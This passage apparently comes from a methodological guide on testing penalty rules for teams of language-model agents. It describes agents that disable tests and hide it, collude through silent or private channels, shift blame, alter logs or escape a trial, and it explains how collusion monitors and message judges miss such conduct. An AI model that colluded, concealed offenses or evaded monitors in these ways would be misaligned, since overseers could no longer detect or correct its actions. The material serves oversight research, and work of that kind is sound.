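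The second is an offense with a known culprit. *Aegis* (2025) takes a team's successful runs, alters what one agent reads or replaces what it writes, and keeps the runs that fail as a result. *AgenTracer* (2025) also adds faults to successful runs. In the coding example, the tester's program could disable a test in one agent's name. The tester can then see whether the overseer notices, whom it blames and whether any teammate reports the edit. Asking experts to find the culprit in natural failures is less reliable. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts' first judgments of which agent was responsible had an agreement score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

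An agent that did not choose its offense won't try to hide it, so the tester should also instruct some agents to disable a test and conceal that they did. But a detection tool may then pick up the instruction instead of the offense. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) examined tools that look for collusion in a model's internal activations, and included agents that received the same instruction to collude but refused. One tool flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. Another distinguished the two groups no better than chance. A penalty based on either tool would also fall on agents that had refused to collude.

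Mohsin and Rahman also gave every agent the same prompt and let each choose whether to collude. A tool trained on those choices could partly distinguish colluders from refusers, even without access to the instruction, but it caught only 45% of attempts when the researchers limited false alarms to 1%. A tester should therefore include agents that refuse, and check any tool against offenses that agents chose to commit.

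### Comparing four rules

The tester should run the same jobs under four rules: no penalty, a group penalty, a penalty on the most likely culprit, and counterfactual credit. The no-penalty run is essential as a control. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* cites an audit in which most reported group effects among language-model agents vanished or reversed once researchers added proper controls. Agents under all four rules should also get the same explanation of what they must not do, since in Cahyono's experiment a message naming the violation affected one model much more than the penalty alone did.

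A fair comparison sets the penalty under each rule high enough to deter misbehavior. Penalizing only the most likely culprit sometimes misses the real one, so that penalty has to be larger than a group penalty to deter equally well. Using the same size for both would make penalizing the most likely culprit look worse than it is.

Counterfactual credit takes more preparation. Li and colleagues require that the comparison not depend on what the agent did in the current run. If an agent disabled a test, this means restarting the job from just before that edit, because the other agents may already have reacted to it. The overseer also needs records of which agent wrote what. If counterfactual credit performs best, some of its advantage may come from these better records, which could also have improved the overseer's best guess.

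| What the tester records | How | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| True violations | The tester's own log of every edit | Whether agents behave better |
| Detection | The share of known offenses that the overseer finds | Whether offenses have become harder to find |
| Reports | The share of witnesses that report what they saw | Whether the penalty keeps witnesses quiet |
| False accusations | The share of reports and penalties that name an innocent agent | Whether agents shift blame |
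| Task success | Hidden tests, and the number of repairs made | Whether agents have stopped doing useful work |
| Messages about concealment | A judge that reads every message | Whether agents plan to hide offenses |

The tester should take these measurements with tools that the penalty doesn't use, as Park did by running hidden tests that never affected training. A judge that reads messages also needs to be checked on honest runs. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* quotes a researcher who told Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behavior in agents' conversations. The model marked every run as collusion, including the honest ones.

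Task success can also mislead. In one experiment in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, a program rewrote a model's instructions to raise the team's score. Success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of agents that paid to check for a teammate's hidden danger fell from 51% to almost zero. The most attractive option had always been the unsafe one, so the agents had learned to avoid it without checking. Success fell to 12.5% when the danger no longer followed that pattern, and to zero when the least attractive option was the unsafe one. If a tester always plants the bug in the same file, coding agents could similarly learn to be careful only with that file.

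### How many runs the test needs

Rare offenses take many runs to measure. Let *p*₁ be the violation rate without a penalty and *p*₂ the rate with one. The number of runs needed under each rule is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of finding a real one. By this formula, detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 runs per rule, or about 9,300 for all four.

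Comparing three penalties with no penalty also increases the chance of a false positive. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by three corrects for this and raises the number of runs needed to about 3,100 per rule. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this kind of sample-size calculation and a somewhat more efficient correction.

A trial needs far fewer runs if it uses jobs that tempt agents more strongly to misbehave. If agents disable tests in 20% of especially difficult jobs and a penalty halves that rate, about 200 runs per rule are enough to detect the drop. The result may not hold for ordinary work, but a penalty that fails on tempting jobs is unlikely to be worth a larger trial.

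Measuring detection takes even fewer runs if the tester plants the offenses. About 36 planted offenses per rule are enough to notice a fall in the detection rate from 50% to 20%. If offenses occur naturally in 2% of runs, collecting that many would take about 1,800 runs. A tester can therefore find out that agents have become better at hiding offenses long before it can tell whether they are committing fewer.

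These figures assume that every run is independent. Runs by the same team are not, because agents that remember an earlier job may repeat what they did in it. A team that has disabled one test is more likely to disable another, so its tenth job adds less information than the first job of a new team. If each team does *m* jobs, and *ρ* is the correlation between two jobs by the same team, the number of runs has to grow by a factor of

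1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With ten jobs per team and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the tester needs about 8,600 runs from 860 teams for each rule. If each team either always cheats or never does, the tester needs 2,300 teams, no matter how many jobs each completes. Counting the five agents in one run as five separate observations would be the same mistake.

The correction can be large. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on a reading test tripled after allowing for the dependence between questions about the same passage. Bringing it back down would take about nine times as many questions. Miller also recommends comparing results question by question when two models take the same test. A tester can compare penalty rules in the same way by giving every rule the same jobs with the same planted bugs, which removes some of the variation due to the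 jobs.

If the penalty works through training, the tester also has to train several copies of the model under each rule, with different random seeds. Zhou and Tao got very different models by changing only the seed, so even 10,000 runs of one trained model wouldn't show how the rule usually affects behavior.

### Measuring collusion by losses and by messages

A group penalty gives agents a reason to cooperate against the overseer, and the tester needs a way to measure whether they do. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measure collusion both by the loss it causes and by what agents say. In their experiments, teams of agents share out software tasks, schedule meetings or move patients and supplies between hospitals. The value of every combination of choices is known, so the researchers can calculate what the team lost. If *F* is the team's total score, *x* the choices it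 made and *x*\* the best choices it could have made, the loss, or regret, is

*F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x*)

A team can also lose points through incompetence, so Nakamura and colleagues compare how much different agents lose. An agent's regret is the most it could have scored, given the others' choices, minus what it scored. The "coalition advantage" is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected colluders. If the suspects each fall 1 point short of their best and the others each fall 6 points short, the advantage is 5.

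For the second measure, a language model reads the agents' messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5. On 36 transcripts, its ratings agreed with people's ratings about as well as one person's agreed with other people's, although such a small sample could hide a real difference.

| | Messages suggest collusion | Messages look harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Choices favor the suspects** | Direct collusion | Hidden collusion |
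| **Choices do not favor them** | Collusion "on paper" | No sign of collusion |

Agents may plan to collude and fail because they coordinate badly, because others have already taken the best tasks, or because their role gives them too little influence. They may also favor each other without saying anything suspicious. In Mohsin and Rahman's experiments, which had groups vote between two options, no colluder argued publicly for the group's secret choice before the vote in 57% of attempts, so a judge that read only the public messages had almost no evidence to find.

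The two measures disagreed when Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. Across 19 models, the judge's rating rose by an average of 0.51 points, too much to be chance. Coalition advantage rose with 11 of the models, but the average increase could easily be chance. Some of the rise in ratings may reflect writing style, since the rating rose for the wordier Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did not change for the terse Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiment also could not separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel, which might simply help two agents coordinate.

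The most worrying result in a trial of penalties is that suspicious messages fall but losses do not, because this suggests that agents have learned to keep quiet. The tester can measure losses by comparing a team's score on hidden tests with an honest team's score on the same job. This comparison will miss cases where an agent disabled a test that would have passed anyway, so the tester still needs to count true violations.

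During the trial, agents should not learn what the judge finds. In another of Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, a monitor read the private channel and posted any secret deals where the whole team could see them. The colluders' average advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. Posting the deals is useful as a safeguard, but in a trial it would mix the monitor's effect with the penalty's.

### Checking whether the result lasts

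A penalty that works for one team over a few jobs may fail later. Cahyono's method suits this problem because it saves agents' histories and continues each under different conditions, which allows the tester to compare every team with itself. The tester could save each team at the end of the trial and continue it in three ways.

One test is to remove the penalty. If violations return at once, the penalty has to be permanent. The tester should also measure again how often offenses are detected, because agents that learned to hide offenses under the penalty may keep hiding them after it is removed.

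Another test is to replace some teammates, both with new agents and with agents that habitually break the rule. Good behavior might not last if it depends on what members expect of one another.

The third is to enlarge the team. In the earlier example, where each agent misbehaves 1% of the time and the overseer imposes one penalty however many offenses it detects, a penalty of 3 points is more than enough to deter agents in a team of five. It no longer deters them once the team has more than 81 members, and a trial with only five agents would not reveal this.

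The tester should also vary the task. Luo and colleagues tested their trained agents with a reworded rule, and with the limit on message length halved and doubled. Collusion stayed at or near zero in settings where untrained agents colluded in at least 40% of rounds. The tester should also check that agents have not learned to refuse everything, for example by seeing whether coding agents still change tests that are wrong.

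### Signs that should stop a trial

The tester should agree on stopping signs before the trial starts, when nobody yet has a reason to explain them away. Any of these would justify stopping:

- The overseer finds clearly fewer of the planted offenses than it did before the penalty.
- Agents alter logs, or agree on a false account of what happened.
- Agents communicate through a channel that nobody gave them, as OpenAI's agents did.
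- Agents plant evidence against one another or sabotage one another's work.
- The overseer penalizes an innocent agent more often than the culprit under a rule meant to single out the culprit.
- Agents that expect a penalty anyway go on to commit worse offenses.
- Agents finish much less useful work, or stop making edits that carry any risk.
- An agent reaches a system outside the trial.

One confirmed case of altered logs, a secret channel, sabotage or an escape from the trial is enough. The other signs need a threshold, such as the detection rate falling from 50% to below 30% over at least 40 planted offenses.

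The tester can check for harm as often as they like, because a false alarm only delays the trial. But stopping early to declare success makes a false positive more likely. If the tester checks up to ten times at the 5% level and stops at the first significant difference, they will find one about 19% of the time even if the penalty does nothing.
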